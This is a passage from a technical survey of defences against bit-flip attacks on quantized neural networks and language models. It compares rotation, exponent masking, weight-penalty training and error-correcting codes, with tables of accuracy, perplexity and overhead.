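Liu and Chen found no failures in 1,000 trials per model with random flips, which is strong evidence but can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. An earlier version of RoR, with a simpler rotation, reduced the failure rate from 5.35% to 0.10% on OPT-125M and from 3.15% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B, over 2,000 trials each.

The next table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after progressive bit search attacked models protected by RoR.

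| Model | 30 flips | 50 flips | 75 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.35 | 64.84 | 93.92 | 139.35 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.07 | 11.07 | 11.09 | 32.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.20 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.25 | 6.35 | 6.57 | 6.84 |

The two large models barely change under attack. After 30 chosen flips, the rotated Llama-2-7B has a perplexity only 0.02 above the intact, unrotated model's 5.18, so the rotation itself can have done almost no harm. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on four MMLU subjects, which Liu and Chen describe as close to its score before the attack. The 71.5% is based on 400 questions and has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

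The small models need more mixing. With the lighter setting that suits the 7-billion-weight models, SmolLM2-360M's perplexity rose to 3.38 million after 100 flips. Liu and Chen chose the setting for each model size based partly on the results of these same attacks, so the figures for small models may somewhat overstate the protection.

Much of the protection comes from rotation in general. Engineers already use a rotation method called QuaRot to spread out large values in language models so that the models can use fewer bits per number. QuaRot was not designed as a defence, but a version of it kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 71.25% on the same MMLU questions after 100 flips, practically the same as RoR. RoR did better on the smaller models, where QuaRot eventually failed. For a large model that already uses QuaRot, switching to RoR probably adds little robustness.

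RoR's clearer advantage over QuaRot is speed. The table gives the increase in storage and time over an unprotected 8-bit model on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. Reading the prompt and generating new tokens are separate stages with different slowdowns.

| Model | RoR, storage | RoR, prompt | RoR, each new token | QuaRot, prompt | QuaRot, each new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.58% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 68.2% | 15.1% |
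| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.20% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) | 0.10% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

QuaRot needs even less extra storage, at most 0.1%. RoR's extra storage holds the order of the inputs, their signs and the amount of mixing for each. The relative overhead of both methods tends to fall as models grow, because the main multiplication grows faster than the work of rotating the inputs.

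### Attackers who know the rotation

An attacker who knows Q can calculate how to reproduce a particular error in the rotated model. In the two-input example, moving the first original weight by 1.28 has the same effect as moving the rotated weights by 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.768 and 0.8 × 1.28 = 1.024. The output error is 3 × 0.768 + 4 × 1.024 = 6.4, as before. In a real layer, the attacker would have to change hundreds or thousands of weights by exact amounts.

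Liu and Chen counted the bit flips needed to reproduce the three single-flip failures in this way.

| Model | No rotation | RoR | Weights changed with RoR | QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1,906 | 512 | 2,714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6,133 | 2,048 | 12,341 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 12,197 | 4,095 | 12,264 |

By comparison, reproducing the failures against FaR took one to six flips.

These numbers don't measure how many flips would break a rotated model, because an attacker can do damage without reproducing the damage a flip would have done before the rotation. For OPT-125M, the count was 1,906, but progressive bit search pushed the model's perplexity above 100 with at most 100 flips. The earlier version of the paper called bypassing RoR physically impossible. The revised version narrows the claim and states that the counts are not a lower limit on all possible attacks.

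The search results in the previous section are therefore the better guide, but progressive bit search missed sets of flips in image classifiers that were far more damaging than those it found, and it may do the same in language models.

An informed attacker could also target values other than the rotated weights. The tests allow flips only in the 8-bit weights of linear layers, not in the scales, the normalization layers, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) or the stored description of the rotation. In the speed tests, each output of a layer had its own 32-bit floating-point scale, and one flip in that scale's top exponent bit would ruin every weight for that output, rotated or not. The excluded parts are small compared with the linear layers, so an ordinary error-correcting code could protect most of them with little overhead, though a large embedding table would add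 more.

### Clearing the top exponent bit

Like FaR, rotation suits quantized models, because shrinking the input does little to limit the damage from a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents FlipGuard, a framework that deals with this bit directly.

In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, only 1,445 have an absolute value above 2. All the others have a 0 in the top exponent bit. FlipGuard limits every weight's absolute value to just under 2, then sets that bit to 0 before the model uses the weight. This exactly repairs any flip that turned the bit into a 1. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's weight scaling had no way to reset the top exponent bit after a flip.

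The mask needs no retraining apart from the effect of clipping those few weights. FlipGuard's other half does. It flips random bits in a copy of the model during fine-tuning and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × difference between the outputs of the damaged and intact models

Chen and colleagues' method resembles RandBET, except that it trains the damaged copy of the model to imitate the intact one. Combining it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, reduces the training overhead. With LoRA, fine-tuning GPT-2 took 22% longer than usual.

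The table shows results with errors in 1% of the numbers. SST-2 involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last row gives perplexity.

| Model and test | No flips | Flips, unprotected | Flips, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.18% | 76.12% | 85.39% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 92.73% | 75.61% | 80.58% |
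| Llama 3.2, SQuAD | 86.17 | 67.84 | 78.35 |
| Llama 3.2, GSM8K | 44.41% | 32.35% | 38.84% |
| GPT-2, Wikitext-103 | 40.45 | 92.64 | 56.29 |

FlipGuard recovers 29% to 70% of the loss in these rows. On GPT-2 with SST-2, exponent protection alone raised accuracy under bit flips from 75.61% to 78.34%, while fine-tuning alone raised it to 77.32%. Exponent protection, which needs fewer resources, can therefore provide more than half of the benefit.

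In the published algorithm, an error rate of 1% means that one weight in a hundred has one flipped bit. For 32-bit weights, that is a bit error rate of only about 0.03%, close to the rate in Liu and Chen's random tests.

Some of the results are also hard to believe at that rate. Flipping one random bit in 1% of GPT-2's weights would hit the top exponent bit of about 39,000 weights and make most of them enormous. An unprotected model should do no better than guessing, yet Chen and colleagues report 75.61% accuracy. A SEC-DED code raised accuracy only to 76.52%, although with so few flips per codeword it should have corrected about 98% of them. Either the simulation differed from the description or something limited the size of the errors. Masking the top exponent bit is still a sensible precaution for floating-point weights, since the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on these tests.

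Chen and colleagues also compared parts of GPT-2 by flipping the same number of bits in each. After 1,000 flips, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.73% to 88.34% when the flips were in the embeddings, but only to 92.23% when they were in the large linear layers that follow attention. This is another reason to protect the embeddings that RoR leaves out. FlipGuard's tests use only random flips, but an attacker could avoid the masked bit and choose sign bits instead.

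### A small trial with retraining

Rahaman and Bhunia tried LEAN, their penalty on outlying and sensitive weights, on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They trained each model for one pass over a million tokens of WikiText-2 and compared it with a control given the same further training without the penalty. Training at this scale takes little compute, so the trial mainly tests whether LEAN works on language models.

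The sensitive tail shrank less than in image classifiers, and the models became worse at predicting text.

| Model | λ | Tail after LEAN | Perplexity, control and LEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10 | 0.58% | 13.86, 14.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 0.43% | 11.47, 12.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 0.19% | 11.47, 13.96 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3 | 0.29% | 10.78, 12.90 |

The tail is 1% in each control. On Qwen2-1.5B, λ = 3 was too strong. Rahaman and Bhunia explain that λ should be smaller for a larger model because the penalty adds up over more weights. Choosing λ for a much larger model could take several expensive runs.

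They then attacked the models with a progressive search restricted to sign bits. Without an error-correcting code, all three models failed within 10 flips, with or without LEAN, reaching perplexities above one million. The next table shows perplexity when a code protects the top 1% of weights in each model's own ranking. The runs use λ = 10 for Qwen2-0.5B and λ = 3 for the other two models.

| Model | Version | No flips | 10 flips | 20 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
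|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | control | 14.3 | 29.5 | over 1 million | over 1 million | over 1 million |
| | LEAN | 14.7 | 15.0 | 115 | over 1 million | over 1 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | control | 12.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 122 | 210 |
| | LEAN | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | control | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | over 1 million | over 1 million |
| | LEAN | 13.0 | 13.1 | 16.3 | over 1 million | over 1 million |

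On Llama-3.2-1B, LEAN made the coded model worse up to 20 flips and better from 50 onwards, so a defender would prefer it only if they expected a long attack. On Qwen2-0.5B, LEAN helped at 10 and 20 flips, though Rahaman and Bhunia call a perplexity of 115 usable, which is generous. On Qwen2-1.5B, it only made the model worse. Like the tests on image classifiers, these tests did not run an actual error-correcting code, so an attacker who puts more flips in one codeword than the code can correct could do more damage than the results show.

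Rotation looks stronger than LEAN on the one model where the two can be roughly compared. Without an error-correcting code, Llama-3.2-1B protected by the earlier version of RoR had a perplexity of 13.56 after 20 chosen flips, up from 9.06, while LEAN had already failed at 10 flips. The two attacks used different settings, so the exact numbers are not comparable, but the settings are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two methods could work together, since LEAN's range penalty shrinks the change a flip makes to a weight, and rotation shrinks the input that multiplies that change.

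## Protection and cost compared on the same models

Most published flip counts, like those for rotation and LEAN, are hard to compare because the networks, bits per weight, attacks and stopping rules differ. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 541 flips for a ResNet-20 with binary weights. Rakin, Yang and colleagues report 89 for the same kind of network, but that is the attacker's best result from three runs.

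Comparing counts across methods is even less reliable. An attacker needed 58 flips to lower the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 transformer with FaR by 10%, and 42 flips to reduce a clustered ResNet-20 to random guessing on CIFAR-10. The networks, tasks and damage all differ, so the larger number does not make FaR the stronger defence. Some papers use other units. *ObfusBFA* (2025) reports that hiding a network's weights among dummy layers and neurons increases the number of rounds an attack needs by 160,831%.

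### Five methods under one attack

Rahaman and Bhunia compared LEAN with four earlier methods on the same 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They gave each method ten epochs of further training and then ran progressive bit search on every layer. The attacker could see the weights, the gradients and, for methods that used a code, which bits it covered.

The attack was run with and without an error-correcting code that covers the top four bits of the 1% of weights ranked most sensitive within each network. The table gives accuracy after the stated number of flips. The tail is again measured against the ordinary network's threshold.

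| Training | Tail | No code, 10 flips | No code, 25 | No code, 50 | Code, 100 flips | Code, 200 | Code, 300 | Code, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00% | 41% | 11% | 10% | 93% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Clustering | 0.89% | 44% | 11% | 10% | 95% | 33% | 22% | 14% |
| Hessian-aware | 1.01% | 44% | 11% | 10% | 95% | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| FaR | 1.05% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 45% | 12% |
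| WCAT | 0.17% | 80% | 48% | 18% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 75% |
| LEAN | 0.11% | 81% | 36% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Without a code, every network's accuracy falls to or near chance after 50 to 100 flips. WCAT and LEAN keep accuracy at about 80% after ten flips, but the attack's search soon finds enough other weights to damage.

The code keeps the search from using its best targets, so the result depends on how much harm flips in the remaining weights can do. In the ordinary network, the weights just outside the top 1% are nearly as sensitive as those just inside it. WCAT and LEAN both reduce the flip step, which leaves far fewer dangerous weights outside the code.

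A network with a small tail can still be vulnerable to bit flips. One trained with only LEAN's range penalty had a tail of 0.13%, smaller than WCAT's, but its accuracy fell to 49% after 500 flips.

### How reliable the ranking is

WCAT and LEAN differ greatly from the other methods, but the ranking within each group is uncertain because most rows come from one training run and one attack. For another experiment, Rahaman and Bhunia trained a second ordinary ResNet-18, which kept 78% accuracy after 300 flips with the same code, compared with 17% for the one in the table. That gap is wider than the one between ordinary training and FaR. A branch of the second model's training run that used LEAN for the last ten epochs kept only 31%, so LEAN can do worse than ordinary training if the schedule is wrong.

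The LEAN result at 300 flips is more reliable, because all three training runs kept 94% accuracy. At 500 flips, two runs stayed at 94%, but the third fell to chance. The three runs average about 66%, below the 75% from WCAT's single run, so this test does not settle which method withstands more flips.

The comparison also favours LEAN. Its developers ran the test and gave every method ten epochs of training, a schedule that suits LEAN. WCAT's inventors trained their CIFAR networks for 300 epochs, and clustering and Hessian-aware training may also need more than ten. Nazari and colleagues designed FaR for transformers, and it relies partly on hiding the rewired connections, but this test used a convolutional network and an attacker with access to its gradients.

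As in their other tests, Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that any flip in a covered bit would be corrected, and didn't run the error-correcting code. Their proposed code corrects up to 12 flips per codeword, so 500 flips would be enough to overload 38 codewords, each holding the top bits of about ten sensitive weights. Progressive bit search isn't designed to overload codewords, and Rahaman and Bhunia acknowledge that a search designed to do so might be more effective. Their result also depends on scattering neighbouring weights across codewords, which proved essential in the SANAI tests by Rahaman and colleagues.

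LEAN also did better than ordinary training on an ImageNet ResNet-18, with a reported accuracy of 83% after 100 flips, compared with 69%. But the network's accuracy without any flips is only 69.9%, so the 83% must be either an error or a different measure of accuracy.

### Less parity for the same guarantee

A network with fewer sensitive weights needs fewer parity bits. Rahaman and Bhunia measured the saving on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by looking for the smallest share of weights that the code had to cover to meet a fixed guarantee. Accuracy had to stay at 95% when 6% of the bits in the protected weights flipped at random, and it could not fall at all after 25 chosen flips.

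| Training | Weights covered | Parity, share of weight bits | Accuracy lost after 25 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.52 points |
| Ordinary | 19.2% | 17.6% | 0.48 points |
| Ordinary | 20.0% | 18.0% | 0 |
| LEAN, λ = 10 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0 |
| LEAN, λ = 40 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.16 points |

LEAN lowers the parity from 18.0% to 4.8% of the weight bits. Neither version takes extra memory, because the parity is stored in the low bits of insensitive weights, but the smaller amount leaves more of those weights intact.

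The saving depends on how strict the guarantee is. A designer who can accept losing half a point of accuracy needs only 11.5% parity for the ordinary network, which narrows LEAN's advantage unless its own parity can shrink too. In the earlier test, the ordinary network kept 93% accuracy after 100 flips with a code on 1% of its weights, which takes about 0.9% parity. Most of the 18.0% parity therefore prevents only the last small loss of accuracy. LEAN with the smaller tail (λ = 40) missed the guarantee by 0.16 points, or 16 images in a test set of 10,000.

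Rahaman and Bhunia also flipped 6% of the bits in the weights that the code did not cover. They report 88.0% accuracy for the ordinary network with 20% coverage and 94.1% for LEAN with 5.3% coverage. These figures seem too high, because the same error rate in a sensitive quarter of a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to 15.0% in the SANAI tests. Rahaman and Bhunia note that the result of a single run depends on which layers the errors hit, so the figures are weak evidence about random faults.

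### Targeted attacks

Combining LEAN with a code works much less consistently against *T-BFA*, the attack that makes a network mistake one class for another. The table gives the attack's average success rate over three pairs of classes, with 30 flips and a code on 1% of the weights. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for LEAN.

| Data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
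|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7%, 3.9% | 86.1%, 5.3% | 30.2%, 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7%, 70.7% | 85.3%, 55.3% | 93.3%, 28.7% |
| ImageNet | 90.7%, 92.0% | 97.3%, 96.0% | 73.3%, 1.3% |

LEAN and the code nearly stop the attack on CIFAR-10 but give the ImageNet ResNets no protection. On those ResNets, the attack uses last-layer weights that the sensitivity ranking misses, so the code does not cover them. SANAI protected the last layer and stopped most of these attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, which suggests that the problem is the choice of weights to protect rather than the code.

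The ImageNet figures are also noisy. Against the ordinary VGG16, the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time without a code and 73.3% with one. A code can only limit an attacker's options, so the search must have missed better flips in the unprotected network. Each success rate was measured on only 25 images per pair of classes. LEAN had also trained on 40 of the 50 images of each class used for the attack and the test, which gives it an advantage over the ordinary network.

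### Extra coding for 3-bit weights

LEAN's mixed format, which stores most weights in 3 bits, needs a second code. With only the code on the top 1% of weights, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in this format fell to 14% accuracy after 100 flips. Rahaman and Bhunia therefore added a code for the sign bits. Each codeword covers 1,023 sign bits from random places in the network and corrects 19 flips. The second code kept accuracy at 90% after 500 flips and raised storage from 3.29 to 3.63 bits per weight.

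This protection was not enough for every network. Accuracy fell to 38% for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 after 500 flips, and to 8% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 100. For ImageNet, Rahaman and Bhunia used a code that corrects 79 flips per codeword and raised the share of weights stored at 8 bits from 1% to 3%, for a total of 4.09 bits per weight. With these changes, accuracy after 500 flips was 54% for ResNet-18, 70% for ResNet-34, 59% for ResNet-50 and 73% for VGG16.

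Protecting the format also lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet ResNet-50 scores 77.2% in the plain 3.29-bit format but about 72% in the version that withstands attacks, which uses smaller scales so that each flip changes a weight by less. The storage figures again leave out the map that records each weight's format.

Rahaman and Bhunia argue that scattering the sign bits forces an attacker to make 20 flips for every useful one. But an attacker who knows the layout could choose the 20 most damaging of the 1,023 sign bits in a codeword, so the other 19 flips could be useful too.

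### Guarding a small share of the weights

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, report that protecting 1% of the weights is enough even without retraining. They protect the sign bits of selected weights, mainly large ones in the first layers, then attack the network with progressive bit search, using up to ten flips. The table gives the accuracy lost as a share of the network's original accuracy. ViT-B/16 is an image transformer.

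| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights | About 1% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

Protecting 1% nearly nullified the attack on three networks, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. Galil and colleagues nevertheless write that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every model they tried.

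For ResNet-18, this result probably looks so much better than Rahaman and Bhunia's because the test used fewer flips. Their ordinary network, with a code on 1% of its weights, also kept 93% accuracy after 100 flips but had failed by 200, so a test that stopped at ten would have shown almost no damage. The two studies used different data and chose the protected weights differently, but their results are compatible.

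Ten flips were enough to cause MobileNet-V2's loss, so the number of flips does not explain it. This small network also did badly with value-aware parity and E3-CODE, so the share of weights that needs protection probably depends on the network.

Which weights are protected matters more than how many. Galil and colleagues flipped 100,000 random sign bits in 16 especially fragile networks. Protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped, while protecting a much smaller share, chosen by the size of the weights, prevented much of the damage.

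### Attacks that need no gradients

The same ranking by size can guide an attack. The attack by Galil and colleagues needs no training data, and its simplest version never runs the network. After ten sign flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion weights, two sign flips reduced accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero. Misleading gradients need not affect such an attack, so a method that mainly disguises which weights matter may give little protection against it.

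Galil and colleagues found that weight scaling had no effect on their attack. If c × w is stored in floating point, a sign flip turns it into −c × w, and dividing by c gives −w, the same result as without scaling. The tanh transformation has the same weakness, since tanh(−w) = −tanh(w). DeepNcode's longer codewords did not stop the attack either, because an attacker who can see the decoded weights can look for a nearby codeword that decodes to a weight of the opposite sign.

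More surprisingly, Galil and colleagues found that a binary ResNet-18 trained with the *RA-BNN* recipe lost 90.35% of its accuracy after five flips, although Rakin, Yang and colleagues had needed at least 157. All the binary weights in a layer have the same size, so ranking them by size should not help an attacker. The flips may instead have hit numbers that the network keeps at higher precision, but Galil and colleagues do not say which numbers were flipped.

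Abumandour and colleagues show how much damage a flip in those high-precision numbers can do. Quantized networks usually keep a few small groups of them, such as the constants added to each layer's sums and the normalization weights. In six image and speech classifiers, a random flip in a typical group of these numbers caused 65 to 12,000 times as much squared error in the outputs as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. Random flips seldom hit these numbers because they take up so little memory.

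An attacker who targets these numbers does not need to know their values or choose exact bits. In simulation, such flips reduced each of ten models to chance-level performance in at least 81.5% of runs. Successful runs typically took at most 24 flips, even for language models with billions of weights. The attack still worked when training continued during it and when weights had fewer than 8 bits.

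Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences protect only the quantized weights. In-place SEC-DED and binary weights, for example, leave the high-precision numbers exposed. They tested two other kinds of defence. Limiting the signals between layers did not lower the attack's success rate. A second, smaller network used as a check flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but could not restore the right answers.

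These numbers make up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the stored bits in the classifiers and less than 0.04% in the language models. Protecting them with ordinary SEC-DED would therefore add at most about 1.2% to a classifier's storage and 0.005% to a language model's. SEC-DED would correct isolated flips, but Rowhammer has also worked on memory with error correction, so a stronger code or memory on the processor chip would be safer.

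None of these measures protects the program that runs the network. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in compiled code that determines which computations the GPU performs. One flip could turn a language model's output into gibberish, or leave the output correct but make the model roughly 100 times slower. The weights stayed intact, so neither FaR nor LM-Fix stopped the attack.

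### What each method costs

The table lists the costs of the main methods, using the figures from earlier sections. Accuracy lost is measured with no bits flipped and given in percentage points. In the last column, "chosen" means flips meant to lower overall accuracy, and "targeted" means flips meant to produce particular wrong answers. The figures come from different networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

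| Method | Accuracy lost | Storage | Retraining | Inference time | Flips tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.1–1.1 | Unchanged | From scratch | Unchanged | Random, chosen |
| WCAT | Up to 3.5 with a strong penalty | Unchanged | 1–300 epochs | Unchanged | Random, chosen |
| Weight scaling | Almost none | One number per layer | None | One division per weight | Random, chosen |
| Tanh transformation | Up to about 0.25 | Unchanged | 5–200 epochs | One function per weight | Random |
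| Clustering | 0.6–1.7 | Unchanged | With the penalty in place | Unchanged | Chosen, targeted |
| Binary weights | 0–3.7 | One-eighth of 8-bit | From scratch | Not measured | Chosen, targeted |
| Binary weights and signals, widened | 0.8–8.2 | 12–64% less than 8-bit | From scratch | Not measured | Chosen, targeted |
| RandBET | Up to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about 5 on TinyImageNet | Unchanged | About twice the usual computation | Unchanged | Random, chosen |
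| AdvBET | Up to 0.4 | Unchanged | About 12 times the usual gradients | Unchanged | Chosen |
| Aegis | 0.3–2 | 13–220% more | Added classifiers only | 41–54% less | Targeted |
| Hessian-aware training | Up to 1.0 | Unchanged | 1.2 to more than 9 times the usual time | Unchanged | Single, chosen |
| LEAN | Up to 0.5 | Unchanged | Ten epochs at 1.5 times the usual computation | Unchanged | Chosen, targeted |
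| FaR | 0.1–2.0 | 3–9% more | None, but a search of 9–237 hours | 0–15% more | Chosen |
| Ordinary SEC-DED | None | 12.5% more | None | Not measured | Random |
| In-place SEC-DED | Almost none | Unchanged | Up to 20 epochs | No increase expected | Random |
| UniCASE | Up to 0.4 | Half of 32-bit | None | Not measured | Random |
| SANAI | Almost none | Unchanged | None | Decoding when the network loads, not measured | Random, chosen, targeted |
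| DeepNcode | None | 50–125% more | None | 37% more if decoded before every run | Chosen, by calculation |
| Weight nulling | Almost none at 16 bits | Unchanged | None | Not measured | Random |
| RangeGuard | None | Uses existing parity bits | None | Less than 0.05% more, in simulation | Random |
| RoR | Almost none | 0.1–0.6% more | None | 0.5–14% more | Random, chosen |
| FlipGuard | Not measured separately | Unchanged | Fine-tuning, 22% slower than usual | One mask per weight | Random |
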